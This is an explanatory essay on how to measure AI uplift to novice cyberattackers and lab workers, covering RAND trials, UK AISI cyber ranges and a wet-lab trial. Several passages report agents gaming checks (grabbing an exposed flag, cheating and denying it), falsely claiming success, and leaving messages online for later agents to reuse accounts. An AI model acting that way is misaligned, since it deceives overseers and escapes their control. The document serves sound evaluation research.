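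Novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times as fast. Neither difference was statistically significant. The comparison also includes only people who finished, and finishers in the two arms may differ. If AI helped slower novices finish when they would otherwise have failed, their times would lower the AI arm's average speed, and the true speedup for novices could be greater than 2.2 times.

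Safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those refused needed three or more follow-ups. As in RAND's 2023 study of biological attack plans, the results therefore apply to chatbots with their safeguards on, as the public would normally use them.

### Onboarding and execution

AI helped novices in RAND's trial most on the first questions of the attack chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, in contrast to "execution" uplift, in which AI improves performance on all the tasks in the chain. They think AI gave people some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue.

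Completion rates alone can't show whether AI helps novices only with the first step or throughout the task. Suppose a task is a chain of four questions. If 40% of novices without AI answer the first, and 70% of those who reach each later question answer it, about 14% will finish. If one AI system doubles the success rate on the first question and changes nothing else, about 27% will finish. If another raises the first rate to 50% and each of the others to 80%, about 26% will finish.

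Onboarding uplift brings in more attackers who are no better than existing ones at the difficult steps, while execution uplift makes each attacker more capable. Based on its result, RAND urged AI developers to avoid enabling new would-be attackers. It also advised companies to prepare for attackers who persist longer.

Onboarding uplift can also hide execution uplift. If AI gets weaker novices past the first question, the AI arm will contain more weak participants at the second question than the control arm. The two arms could then have similar success rates from that point on, even if AI is helping everyone in the AI arm. To separate the effects, researchers could start some participants partway along the chain, regardless of how they did on the earlier questions.

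With an agent, onboarding mainly means installing it and describing the goal. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical people may find even installation daunting, but they expect this barrier to shrink quickly, partly because chatbots can help people install the agent.

### The same challenges with an agent

RAND re-tested the challenges in April 2026 using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agent solved every challenge, including those that almost no participant had completed. Each took less than an hour, and computing for all of them cost under $20 in total.

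The prompts were simple and contained no meaningful cybersecurity knowledge. A person had to step in only occasionally, when a process hung. Sperisen and colleagues concluded that anyone who could install Claude Code could now solve these challenges in under an hour.

The re-test proved that the agent could do the work. It didn't need a control arm, because one clean success is enough to show this. In the trial, hardly anyone finished the harder chains with eight hours and a chatbot. If even a third of novices could finish them with an agent, the uplift would be far larger than anything RAND measured in 2025.

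The re-test can't show what fraction of novices would complete the whole task. RAND did not randomly assign novices to use the agent, and a prompt that contains no cyber knowledge isn't quite the same as one written by someone who has none. The researchers knew that each challenge had a solution and could recognise when a process had hung, whereas a novice might wait for hours or give up. Some novices would fail to install the agent, and others might stop when it reported a problem. Still, the prompts and the oversight were so simple that I would be surprised if most motivated novices failed.

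The re-test also changed both the models and how they were used. Participants in the trial used 2025 models as chatbots, and RAND later used 2026 models as an agent, so the improvement could come from the newer models, the ability to act, or both. To separate these effects, researchers would need to test old and new models both as chatbots and as agents. The distinction hardly matters for judging today's risk, since an attacker would get the new model and the agent together, but researchers would need it to attribute the improvement to agents.

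RAND saw a model use progress that a different model had already made on a target, which saved it time and money. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about real systems that their owners have only partly repaired after an attack. In a trial, leftover progress would contaminate the results, so researchers would have to restore every target to its original state between participants.

Finally, nobody was monitoring the targets or trying to block intruders. RAND now recommends tests with active defenders, who may have AI of their own. CTF attackers also know where to look. When Wiz and Irregular pointed agents at a whole domain and let them choose their own targets, the agents solved fewer challenges and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. In an investigation of a real security incident, an agent worked for about an hour without finding the cause, and a human investigator who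 started again with a broader search found it in about five minutes. Those agents used models from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but the results show how much a well-defined target can help.

### Evidence on novices who direct agents

As of early December 2026, no published trial appears to have randomly assigned novices to direct an agent or work without one, and then scored whether they completed a cyberattack or a comparable biological task.

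METR's pilot, which concerned AI research, randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a piece of software run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. No group worked without AI, but the study still fits Paskov and colleagues' definition of uplift studies as measuring AI's effect relative to a "status quo", which here was an older model. Researchers could use the same design with novices if they can no longer recruit people willing to work without AI.

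Scale AI's *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) classed some of its tasks as "agentic". The label refers to the format of the tasks and doesn't establish that participants had an agent to do them. The 47 people who attempted the coding and agentic tasks had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program in Python, so they were novices in biology but not in computing.

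*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one student, also one of the paper's two authors, as she directed a cybersecurity agent through five challenges from an Austrian competition. She had about six years of experience with computer systems but almost none in security. She solved four of the challenges and did not solve the other after ten hours and 20 attempts. One beginner's challenge took her seven hours, partly because the agent could not use one of its tools properly and she had to do a calculation by hand. Competitors who answered a survey averaged 1.8 hours on that challenge.

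Her agent ran mostly on Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7, and Sonnet 3.7 was also one of the models in RAND's trial. Her difficulties suggest that the ability to act was not enough alone and that better models partly explain RAND's later success, although the challenges were different and one student is very little evidence.

A larger dataset provides some evidence against skill-levelling. IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a three-day competition run by the training company Hack The Box, with 120 teams that used agents and 958 that did not. Experienced teams that used agents were considerably more productive, while less-skilled teams had weaker outcomes. But Hack The Box did not assign the agents at random, so the teams that used them may have differed from the others in other respects. The result is a reason to include both novices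 and more technical participants in the trial, as RAND did with chatbots.

### Shortcuts

An agent can satisfy a success condition without doing the task. In the Wiz and Irregular tests, one agent failed to break into its target and explored the test environment instead. A configuration mistake had left the flag exposed there, and the agent found and submitted it. The program that checked the flag could not distinguish this from a successful break-in. The researchers noticed what had happened and fixed the environment.

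Wiz and Irregular point out that real attackers are free to cheat, and that an agent may be more dangerous if it looks for unconventional routes. This is a good reason not to fail every participant whose agent does something unexpected. A sensible test is whether the same route would exist outside the trial. If an agent finds a weakness in the target that the designers overlooked, an attacker could have used it too, so the participant should pass. An attacker could not have found the answer in the researchers' own files, so an attempt that relies on them shows nothing about the target.

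METR uses a stricter rule for its software tests, defining cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Counting disallowed strategies as cheating suits a software test, where the user wants the job done in a particular way. It fits a misuse trial less well, because an attacker has no reason to respect such rules.

The choice can greatly change the result. Before OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) estimated the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would need for tasks that the model completes half of the time. METR detected more cheating than it had with any other public model in the same set-up, and calculated the estimate in three ways.

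| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it did not consider any of the three figures robust. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating left no data for several of the long tasks that mattered most. As with dropouts, the missing attempts are not a random sample.

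Researchers running a trial of novices would face the same choice. Suppose six of 20 controls finish, and 12 of 20 people with an agent submit the right flag, five of them through a flaw in the test environment. If the researchers count the five as successes, the uplift is 30 percentage points. If they count them as failures, it is 5 points, and if they leave them out, it is about 17. Counting them as failures is the cautious choice for a claim that AI helps, but it could understate the danger, because some of those agents might have finished properly without the flaw. Researchers could resolve this for an agent working alone by repeating the attempt, but that works less well with a person, who has already seen the task.

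Researchers should write the rule for counting a task as complete before the trial and also report the result under alternative rules. They need full records from both arms, because controls can take shortcuts too. Blinded assessment would be ideal, though an agent's logs will usually reveal which arm a participant was in.

Cheating by models may be becoming less common. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. But researchers can count only the cheating they detect. METR warned in its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol that if later models showed far less bad behaviour, they might have learned to hide it. METR also thought the wording of prompts and instructions could affect how often a model cheats, and novices will word theirs in many different ways.

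### False reports of success

An agent may also tell its user that it has finished when it hasn't. Wiz and Irregular found that agents produced more false positives and exaggerated unimportant findings when they had no flag to aim for. If researchers ask participants whether they succeeded, a novice who trusts the agent will pass on its mistake.

Suppose 14 of 20 participants with an agent say they completed the task, but only nine pass an independent check. In a control group of 20, six say they completed it, and all six pass. The uplift is 40 percentage points by participants' own reports but 15 by the independent check.

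But the check can help the participant. If a program immediately rejects a wrong flag, a novice learns that the agent was mistaken and can have it try again. Some attackers would get similar feedback, for example when a stolen file turns out to be empty. Others would not, particularly in a laboratory, where a failed product can look like a good one. Researchers who want to study attackers without this feedback could let participants submit only once and withhold the result until the end. They would then learn how many people had finished and how many had wrongly believed their agent.

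## Partial progress through the stages of a task

When almost nobody finishes a task, as on the harder attack chains in RAND's cyber trial, completion alone doesn't distinguish between participants. People who test AI models ran into this problem early. In *Cybench*, Zhang, Perry and colleagues (2024) gave eight models 40 capture-the-flag tasks from professional-level competitions. The best model solved seven, and three others tied at three each, so completion couldn't distinguish between those three.

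Zhang and colleagues also divided the tasks into subtasks. Each subtask is a question with one correct answer, and the last one asks for the flag. The agent submits one answer to each question and then gets the next, even if its answer was wrong. The subtask score is the average share of questions the agent answered correctly. The three tied models scored 20.5%, 15.2% and 11.7%.

Ranking by subtask score also changed which model came first. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 17.5% of the whole tasks and OpenAI's o1-preview 10%, but o1-preview had the higher subtask score, 46.8% against 43.9%. Answering questions about a task is a somewhat different skill from working out which questions to ask. The conditions also differed, since agents had up to five turns for each subtask but only 15 for a whole task without subtasks.

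The questions can also help the agent complete the task. In one example from *Cybench*, the agent got four of five questions right, including the flag. It failed to name the file that contained a particular weakness, but the next question included the file's name. The agent scored 80%, although without the questions its mistake might have ended the attempt. Trials of novices run the same risk. RAND built its attack chains out of questions, and if these guide the control group, they give it some of the help that an AI would otherwise have provided, which would make the uplift look smaller.

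### Stages and the evidence for them

Each of the five stages in the server task needs a sign of completion that researchers can check. The server records logins, and a program can look for the software, request the page from inside and outside the server, and test the certificate. Researchers should choose these signs before the trial, because afterwards they could easily judge a near miss more generously in one arm than in the other.

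*Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025), a talk about how the institute tests agents, described two ways to measure partial progress. Evaluators can set checkpoints in advance, or they can review the agent's log afterwards, by hand or with an automatic grader. Reviewing logs suits agents because nearly every command is recorded. A control participant leaves a thinner record, and one at a laboratory bench may leave only a notebook. Assessors who work from logs may therefore find more partial progress in the AI arm simply because they have more to read. Checking the state of the server or the sample avoids this problem, but it misses stages that change neither, such as choosing an approach.

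Researchers also have to decide where one stage ends and the next begins. In *Introducing SOLVE+*, Irregular, a company that tests AI models' cyber abilities, recommends that each step centre on one main skill, such as gathering information or finding a vulnerability, to show which skill makes each part of an attack difficult. The divisions also need to fall where people drop out. Hong and colleagues set milestones fairly late in their laboratory tasks, and these did little to distinguish people who had made substantial early progress from people who had made almost none. The team then divided four of the tasks into finer steps.

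### Four scores for the same record

Suppose a task has six stages, which would take an expert 1, 1, 2, 10, 3 and 3 hours. One participant completes stages 1, 2 and 4, and another completes stages 1, 2 and 3.

| Scoring rule | Stages 1, 2 and 4 | Stages 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages completed | 3/6 = 50% | 3/6 = 50% |
| Longest unbroken run from the start | 2/6 = 33% | 3/6 = 50% |
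| Furthest stage completed | 4/6 = 67% | 3/6 = 50% |
| Expert time for completed stages | 12/20 = 60% | 4/20 = 20% |

The two participants completed the same number of stages. Scoring by the unbroken run puts the second participant ahead, while the other two rules put the first ahead. If people with agents tend to skip stages and controls tend to take them in order, the choice of rule could decide which arm appears to have done better.

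The best rule depends on how the first participant got to stage 4 without completing stage 3. If they found a route that made stage 3 unnecessary, the furthest stage describes their position well. If the researchers gave everyone the result of stage 3 so that nobody would be stuck, a count of completed stages is fairer, because each stage was then a separate test. If the participant found the evidence for stage 4 in a file the researchers had left behind by mistake, only the unbroken run of two stages should count.

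A count also depends on how finely the designers divided the task. If they split stage 1 into four small stages, the task has nine stages and the first participant has completed six of them. The score rises from 50% to 67%, although the participant did nothing more. Weighting by expert time prevents this, because the four new stages still add up to one hour.

Irregular's SOLVE+ formula gives even more influence to the hardest steps. Experts rate the difficulty of each step on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 10, where each extra point stands for a roughly exponential increase. For a task with *n* steps rated s₁ to sₙ, the combined difficulty is

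ln(e^s₁ + e^s₂ + … + e^sₙ − (n − 1)),

plus up to two points for the work of planning and coordinating the whole operation. Without those points, two steps rated 3.0 combine to 3.7, and a step rated 3.0 with one rated 1.9 gives only 3.2. The hardest step therefore largely determines the total.

Irregular designed the formula to rate a task before anyone attempts it, but researchers could use the same exponentials to weight partial progress. In Irregular's worked example, a ten-step espionage operation, the hardest step was rated 3.4 and one of the easier steps was rated 0.8. With exponential weights, the hardest step would count about 13 times as much as the easier one, so a participant could complete most of the steps and still get a low score.

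### One odds ratio for every stage

Researchers can compare the arms' average scores, but an average treats the distance between stages 1 and 2 as equal to the distance between stages 5 and 6. Hong and colleagues used ordinal regression, which needs only the order of the stages. A common version of the model is

logit P(Y ≥ j) = aⱼ + bT.

Here Y is the stage a participant reached, and P(Y ≥ j) is the probability of reaching at least stage j. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds. T is 1 for participants with AI and 0 for controls. Each stage has its own number, aⱼ, which describes how likely controls are to get that far. The effect of AI, b, is the same for every stage, so the model assumes that AI multiplies the odds of reaching each stage by the same factor, e^b.

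If that odds ratio is 2 and half of the controls reach stage 3, the odds of reaching it are 1 to 1 for controls and 2 to 1 in the AI arm, so 67% of AI users reach it. With the same odds ratio, if 5% of controls finish the task, about 9.5% of AI users do. The gains are 17 and 4.5 percentage points, but they correspond to the same effect in the model.

The assumption lets a small trial combine information from every stage, but it is wrong if the AI helps mainly at the start or mainly at the end of the task. The next table shows four stages and two imaginary AI systems. One raises the success rate on the first stage from 60% to 90% and changes nothing else. The other raises the success rate on the last stage, among participants who reach it, from 10% to 50%.

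| Stage completed | Controls | AI that helps at the start | Odds ratio | AI that helps at the end | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 90% | 6 | 60% | 1 |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 3 | 50% | 1 |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 2.25 | 40% | 1 |
| 4 (finished) | 4% | 6% | 1.5 | 20% | 6 |

For the AI that helps at the start, a pattern RAND called onboarding uplift, the odds ratio shrinks at each stage. A model that fits one odds ratio to all the stages will give a value somewhere in between. An estimate of 2.5 would imply that about 9% of AI users finish, when only 6% do. The AI that helps at the end makes people five times as likely to finish, but the model would estimate an odds ratio only a little above 1, because most participants stop before the last stage and the arms don't differ until then. A government that read only the pooled figure would worry more about the first AI, even though the second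 does more to help people finish.

The model can also hide a change in the direction of AI's effect between stages. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 monitored steps, and the exception was the final completion of one task. A single odds ratio above 1 implies that AI users were also more likely to complete that task. Researchers can let b differ between stages, but they then need enough people at each stage to estimate it, and the fewest people reach the last stages of a hard task. At a minimum, they should report the share of each arm that completed every stage next to the pooled ratio.

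### The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

UK AISI has the best-developed scale for measuring an agent's progress through the stages of a task. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks in which an agent has to carry out a whole attack. "The Last Ones" has about 20 machines in four sections, and its 32 steps run from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely. "Cooling Tower" is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes the steps as a sequence that begins once the attacker has access to the network and includes named milestones.

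In UK AISI's comparison of seven models, the average number of steps completed on The Last Ones rose from 1.7 with GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 with Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Both had a budget of 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. None of the seven ever finished the task, so a completion score would have been zero for all of them and would have missed the steady improvement over 18 months that counting steps showed.

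The first completions came in April 2026. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and was the first to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gave an early result for GPT-5.5 of 2 in 10 on The Last Ones; UK AISI later reported 3 in 10.

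| Model on The Last Ones | Token limit | Average steps (of 32) | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

The two rows for Opus 4.6 show why a stage score should be reported with its token budget. UK AISI notes that using more tokens requires no particular technical skill from the operator, and it put the cost of a 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 at roughly $85. A novice could therefore reach later stages just by paying for more tokens.

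Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps also misrepresents a typical run. Three runs completed all 32 steps, so the other seven must have averaged about 18. A model that always stopped at step 22 would have the same average but never take over the network.

The steps also differ greatly in how long they take. Among the seven earlier models, the best single run completed 22 of the 32 steps, or 69%. UK AISI estimated that those steps would take a human expert about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole attack, or 43%. That averages about 16 minutes for each step the agent completed and 48 minutes for each one it didn't.

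The time an expert needs for a task is uncertain. UK AISI later put The Last Ones at 20 hours, six more than the earlier figure. If all six belong to the later steps, the same run's progress falls from 43% to 30%. Expert times for the institute's shorter cyber tasks are also uncertain, because it timed experts on just over a third of them and relied on estimates for the rest.

A low stage score can also be weak evidence of how well an agent would do at later stages. The first version of Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower because it got stuck in the ordinary IT parts, so UK AISI could not tell how well it would have attacked the industrial equipment. On The Last Ones, the open model GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. UK AISI points out that such a record doesn't show whether the agent lacked the skill for one step or could not sustain a long operation.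 Evaluators could find out by giving the agent the result of the step where it stalled. If it then completed another ten steps, it had probably lacked only the skill for that one step.

The two ranges had no active defenders, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. Defenders might stop an agent that set off many alarms at step 5 before it reached step 6, so these scores probably overstate how far the same agents would get on a defended company network.

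### What agents do to the list of stages

When designers score a task by stages, they assume that participants will follow the planned path. In the server task, an agent could install a program that obtains the security certificate automatically and serves the page over an encrypted connection from the start. Because the page would never be available to outsiders without encryption, a strict checker might fail the participant on the fourth stage (showing the page to outsiders) but pass them on the fifth (encryption).

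This happened on a larger scale with Zero Energy, UK AISI's hardest range. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AISI, 2026) explains that the designers planned no route through it, and *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that agents received only an objective. The designers had expected attackers to break into some outward-facing machines first, but a setup error let the agents reach protected systems without doing so. If breaking into those machines were stage 1 of a list, an agent that skipped it and completed every other stage would score 100% for its furthest stage and 0% for its longest unbroken run from the start.

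Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the institute plans to test two starting points separately in the next version, one outside the network and one with access already gained, which would give each its own result. Another solution is to replace the single list of stages with attack trees, as in Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*. These trees branch where an attacker has a choice and record what each step requires. Assessors can credit whichever branch a participant takes, but they still have to decide how to compare partial progress on different branches.

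Neither solution helps when every attempt succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, so a stage score would have had a ceiling effect, as completion did. The models still differed in time and cost, with the median run taking 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

When a novice runs several agents in parallel, the novice's score should depend on whether the agents' progress can be combined. Suppose a novice runs three agents on the six-stage task. One completes stages 1 and 2, another completes 1 and 3, and the last completes 1 and 4. No agent completed more than two stages, but together they completed four different ones. If the agents share what they find, or the novice can pass it between them, four is a fair score for the novice. If each works on its own copy of the target, and nothing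 found on one copy works on another, the four stages can't be combined into one attack.

An agent can also benefit from progress made in an earlier attempt, as Sperisen and colleagues saw in RAND's re-test. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a more deliberate case, in which an agent left messages on the public internet with instructions for reusing its accounts and files, and later agents found and used them. A checker that examines only the target's final state would credit the later agent with stages it never carried out. Resetting the target would not have removed those messages, so researchers also need to know what each attempt created.

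Scoring each stage gives an agent more chances to take the kind of shortcut that can spoil a completion score, because it might pass any checkpoint without doing the work. UK AISI found that every model it tested for cheating tried to cheat, and that the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

Even when an agent follows the list faithfully, equal steps don't represent equal progress. UK AISI observes that AI struggles with some tasks that people do quickly but easily completes others that people find hard. SOLVE+ rates difficulty for humans because difficulty for models is less well established. In the six-stage task, the ten-hour stage might consist of searching thousands of files, which an agent could finish in minutes. The two-hour stage might depend on a program with buttons and menus that the agent can't operate. If progress were measured in expert hours, the agent would get credit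 for half the task by completing the stage that was trivial for it.

Expert time still measures how much skilled labour the AI has replaced, which matters to an attacker who would otherwise have to hire an expert. But it's a poor guide to how close a novice with an agent is to finishing. Researchers could estimate that from how often similar participants go on to finish after reaching each stage, if enough of them finish.

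### Bottleneck stages

Most people who fail a long task fail at the same few stages. Suppose a task has six stages. At each of the first five, 90% of the people who attempt the stage complete it, but only 5% of those who reach the sixth stage complete it. About 3% of those who start will finish the task. The sixth stage is a bottleneck, meaning it stops most of the people who reach it.

An AI that guarantees success on the first five stages but doesn't help with the sixth raises the average from 3.7 stages to about 5.1, but raises completion only from 3% to 5%. A different AI helps only with the sixth stage, raising success there from 5% to 50%. This increases the average only to 4.0 stages, but completion to about 30%. A stage count would therefore rank the first AI well above the second, although the second produces six times as many successful attackers.

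This is the main reason to measure bottlenecks directly. Researchers can start every participant at the hard stage and supply the results of the earlier ones. In a laboratory, for example, participants could begin with a harmless sample that a technician had already prepared. Everyone then provides evidence about the hard stage, including people who would otherwise have failed before reaching it, and the trial can be much shorter. However, researchers do not learn whether novices would have got that far alone, and the materials they supply may contain hints, as the questions in *Cybench* did.

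Knowing the bottleneck also helps defenders. In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argued that cyber evaluations were ad hoc and lacked both systematic reasoning about the phases of an attack and guidance on how to use targeted defences. They proposed examining the whole attack chain. If AI has removed the obstacles before and after a stage that still stops most attackers, a defence at that stage may become much more valuable.

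The stages are hard to choose because researchers must do so before they know where people will fail. Experts can suggest stages, but they may have forgotten what beginners find hard. Hong and colleagues mention that some participants faced barriers at the beginning, when they had to research an approach and work out what materials they needed. An expert might not list either as a stage. Ghanem makes a similar point about competitions, which tend to leave out the tedious exploration that real attacks require because nobody would play for fun if it were included. Ghanem suspects that this exploration includes many of the most important bottlenecks.

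The bottleneck can also differ between the arms. A control participant might fail at writing a program, which an agent does easily, while a participant with an agent fails because they don't notice that it has attacked the wrong machine. If researchers test only the programming stage, they will find a large uplift but miss where people with agents get stuck. Testing only the stage where those people get stuck may show almost no uplift, even though the AI has removed the obstacle that stopped people without it.

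Pilot runs are the best way to find likely bottlenecks. Researchers could watch a few novices attempt the whole task with and without the agent, and run the agent alone many times, since these runs are cheap. Ghanem recommends automatic graders for finding common bottlenecks in hundreds or thousands of logs. Before the main trial, researchers could then name the two or three stages most likely to be bottlenecks. In the trial, they could start some participants at each of these stages and have the rest attempt the whole task, in case the pilot missed a bottleneck.

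Even a good pilot may not stay useful for long. UK AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for some time, but models solved it the first time the institute used it.

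## A laboratory trial scored by completion and by stage

The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is the fullest example of one set of results scored in several ways. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in the summer of 2025. Participants with chatbots did slightly worse on the primary outcome than those without, but better at almost every step. In November 2026, other researchers reviewed the participants' notebooks and found that many people credited with one of those steps had never done it correctly.

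### Tasks, blinding and registration

The five tasks were handling small volumes of liquid (a warm-up), growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample. The middle three formed the "core" sequence. Participants received an objective for each task but no instructions. They had to find a protocol, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

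Active Site kept the tasks biologically separate for safety. Staff supplied the DNA for virus production, so participants who had failed to assemble DNA could still attempt that task, although they first had to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues counted success at all three core tasks as completing the workflow, but no participant carried a single product from start to finish. Their primary outcome was somewhat easier to achieve than end-to-end completion because a flawed product from one task could not ruin the next.

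An independent statistician assigned participants to the arms using a public source of random numbers, so outsiders can check the assignment. Participants used pseudonyms and submitted their samples under secret codes. Two couriers, who had no part in designing or scoring the trial, collected the samples and knew which participants had AI. The staff who tested the samples did not know this, and they received samples from both arms in mixed batches.

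Active Site registered the trial publicly before participants began, and registered a detailed analysis plan later, before the analysts learned who was in which arm. After the trial ended, the team cut the amount of virus required for success to a fifth of the original figure, because participants had received too little DNA to make the original target realistic. It also switched to a statistical test that suits rare successes. The team made both changes before it knew which arm they would help, which reduces the concern that it chose them to favor a particular result.

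### The planned results

Four of the 77 people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five of the 76 controls (6.6%) succeeded at all three core tasks. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The one-sided P value was 0.759, meaning that if AI made no difference, about 76% of such trials would give a result at least this favourable to the AI arm.

The comparison depends on only nine people. If two of the five successful controls had each failed one task, the risk ratio would have been 1.3. Active Site warned that one or two lucky participants could swing the result.

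These nine people were probably unusually capable. If success at assembling DNA had been unrelated to success at producing virus, about 3% of AI users and 2% of controls would have completed the core sequence. The actual rates were two to three times as high, so people who succeeded at one hard task tended to succeed at the other. The primary outcome therefore mostly reflects how a few strong novices did and is weak evidence about the typical participant.

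The team also planned to compare success at each task and at an intermediate milestone. Among AI users, 82% completed the warm-up, compared with 78% of controls. The next table shows the other four tasks.

| Task | Reached milestone (AI / control) | Risk ratio | Succeeded (AI / control) | Risk ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 75.3% / 64.5% | 1.17 | 68.8% / 55.3% | 1.25 |
| Assembling DNA | 28.6% / 23.7% | 1.21 | 15.6% / 18.4% | 0.85 |
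| Producing virus | 13.0% / 13.2% | 0.99 | 18.2% / 11.8% | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 18.2% / 9.2% | 1.97 | 10.4% / 6.6% | 1.58 |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but on two tasks the apparent effect of AI depends on whether it is measured by milestone or by success. In DNA assembly, more AI users than controls reached the milestone, but fewer succeeded. Only 12 of the 22 AI users who reached the milestone went on to succeed, compared with 14 of 18 controls. AI may have helped weaker participants reach the milestone, or it may have been less useful for the last part of the task. With so few people, the difference could also be due to chance.

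In virus production, the arms were level at the milestone, but AI users were ahead at the end. Fourteen AI users succeeded, although only ten reached the milestone. The milestone required a minimum share of cells to take up the DNA, while success depended on how much virus the participant produced. The team had made the success criterion easier to meet, which probably made the mismatch worse. If more people pass the final check than the milestone, the milestone is a poor measure of progress towards success. When the team later divided the task into finer steps, it used a much lower threshold for the share of cells that took up the DNA.

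AI users did better at growing cells in every analysis, but the difference was not always statistically significant. Among all participants, the difference in success rates narrowly missed significance (P = 0.059). That analysis included 25 people who left early or missed too many sessions. Four of them had succeeded anyway, and the other 21 counted as failures. Among the 128 who attended nearly all the sessions, 79.7% of AI users and 62.5% of controls succeeded, a significant difference (P = 0.025). AI users also succeeded about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02), when people who never succeeded were assigned the full length of the study.

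The team planned all three analyses, but classed the one restricted to regular attenders as supporting evidence and the analysis of time as exploratory. It also compared times for six outcomes. If AI had no effect on any of them and the tests were independent, there would be about a 26% chance of at least one P value below 0.05. AI probably did help people grow cells, since AI users succeeded more often, finished faster and needed fewer attempts. But reporting only one of the three P values could make the evidence look either negative or fairly strong, depending on which one was chosen.

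### Why the trial had too little power

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Active Site based its power calculation on pilot simulations, which were badly wrong about two of the three core tasks.

| Core task | Controls: assumed | Controls: observed | AI arm: assumed | AI arm: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing cells | 53% | 55.3% | 58% | 68.8% |
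| Assembling DNA | 58.5% | 18.4% | 85.5% | 15.6% |
| Producing virus | 42% | 11.8% | 63% | 18.2% |
| All three | 18.8% | 6.6% | 40.4% | 5.2% |

Outside forecasters were also too optimistic. In a companion study by the Forecasting Research Institute, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, biology experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 12% of controls and 27% of AI users would complete the core tasks.

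With the assumed rates, about 75 people in each arm would have given the trial 90% power. With the 6.6% completion rate that controls achieved, it had about 36% power to detect an odds ratio of 2, which would raise completion to about 12%. Almost two-thirds of such trials would therefore fail to detect an AI system that nearly doubled the number of successful novices.

The trial was better at detecting the effect its designers had expected. Their assumed completion rates correspond to an odds ratio of about 2.9, and the trial had 73% power to detect an odds ratio of 3. Whether the primary result ruled out the expected effect depends on the scale. The designers expected AI to raise completion by 21.6 percentage points, which is well above the observed confidence interval, from a loss of 9.9 points to a gain of 6.9. As a risk ratio, the same expected effect is about 2.1, which is inside the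 interval of 0.24 to 2.62.

Both readings are correct. So few controls finished that even a doubling would have added only about seven successes per hundred people. One of the trial's senior authors wrote in a METR post (2026) that the result surprised most experts and superforecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. Lowering them was reasonable if they had expected mid-2025 chatbots to help large numbers of novices finish, but the result is much weaker evidence against chatbots doubling a small number of successes.

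### Smaller steps and pooled estimates

To learn more about people who had not finished, Hong and colleagues divided the four main tasks into 22 steps. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of them. The researchers described their findings about partial progress as exploratory, and the division into steps was not among the planned comparisons listed in their paper.

The steps are far from independent. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task also counts at the first four, so an early lead tends to persist. This makes chance a more plausible explanation than it would be if each step were an independent coin toss. In that case, a result at least this lopsided in favour of AI would occur about once in 180,000 trials. Seven of the steps could also be completed without doing anything correctly. Four were participants' own reports that they had started a task, and three were requests for materials, which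 counted even if the materials were wrong. These seven steps show that AI users were more willing or able to begin, which matters if novices often give up before trying, but not that AI made the work any better.

The ordinal model summarised the steps with one odds ratio for each task. Its estimated probability that AI helped people get further ranged from 81% to 96% across tasks. So even if the model's assumptions are right, there is about a one-in-five chance that AI did not help people get further on the task with the weakest evidence.

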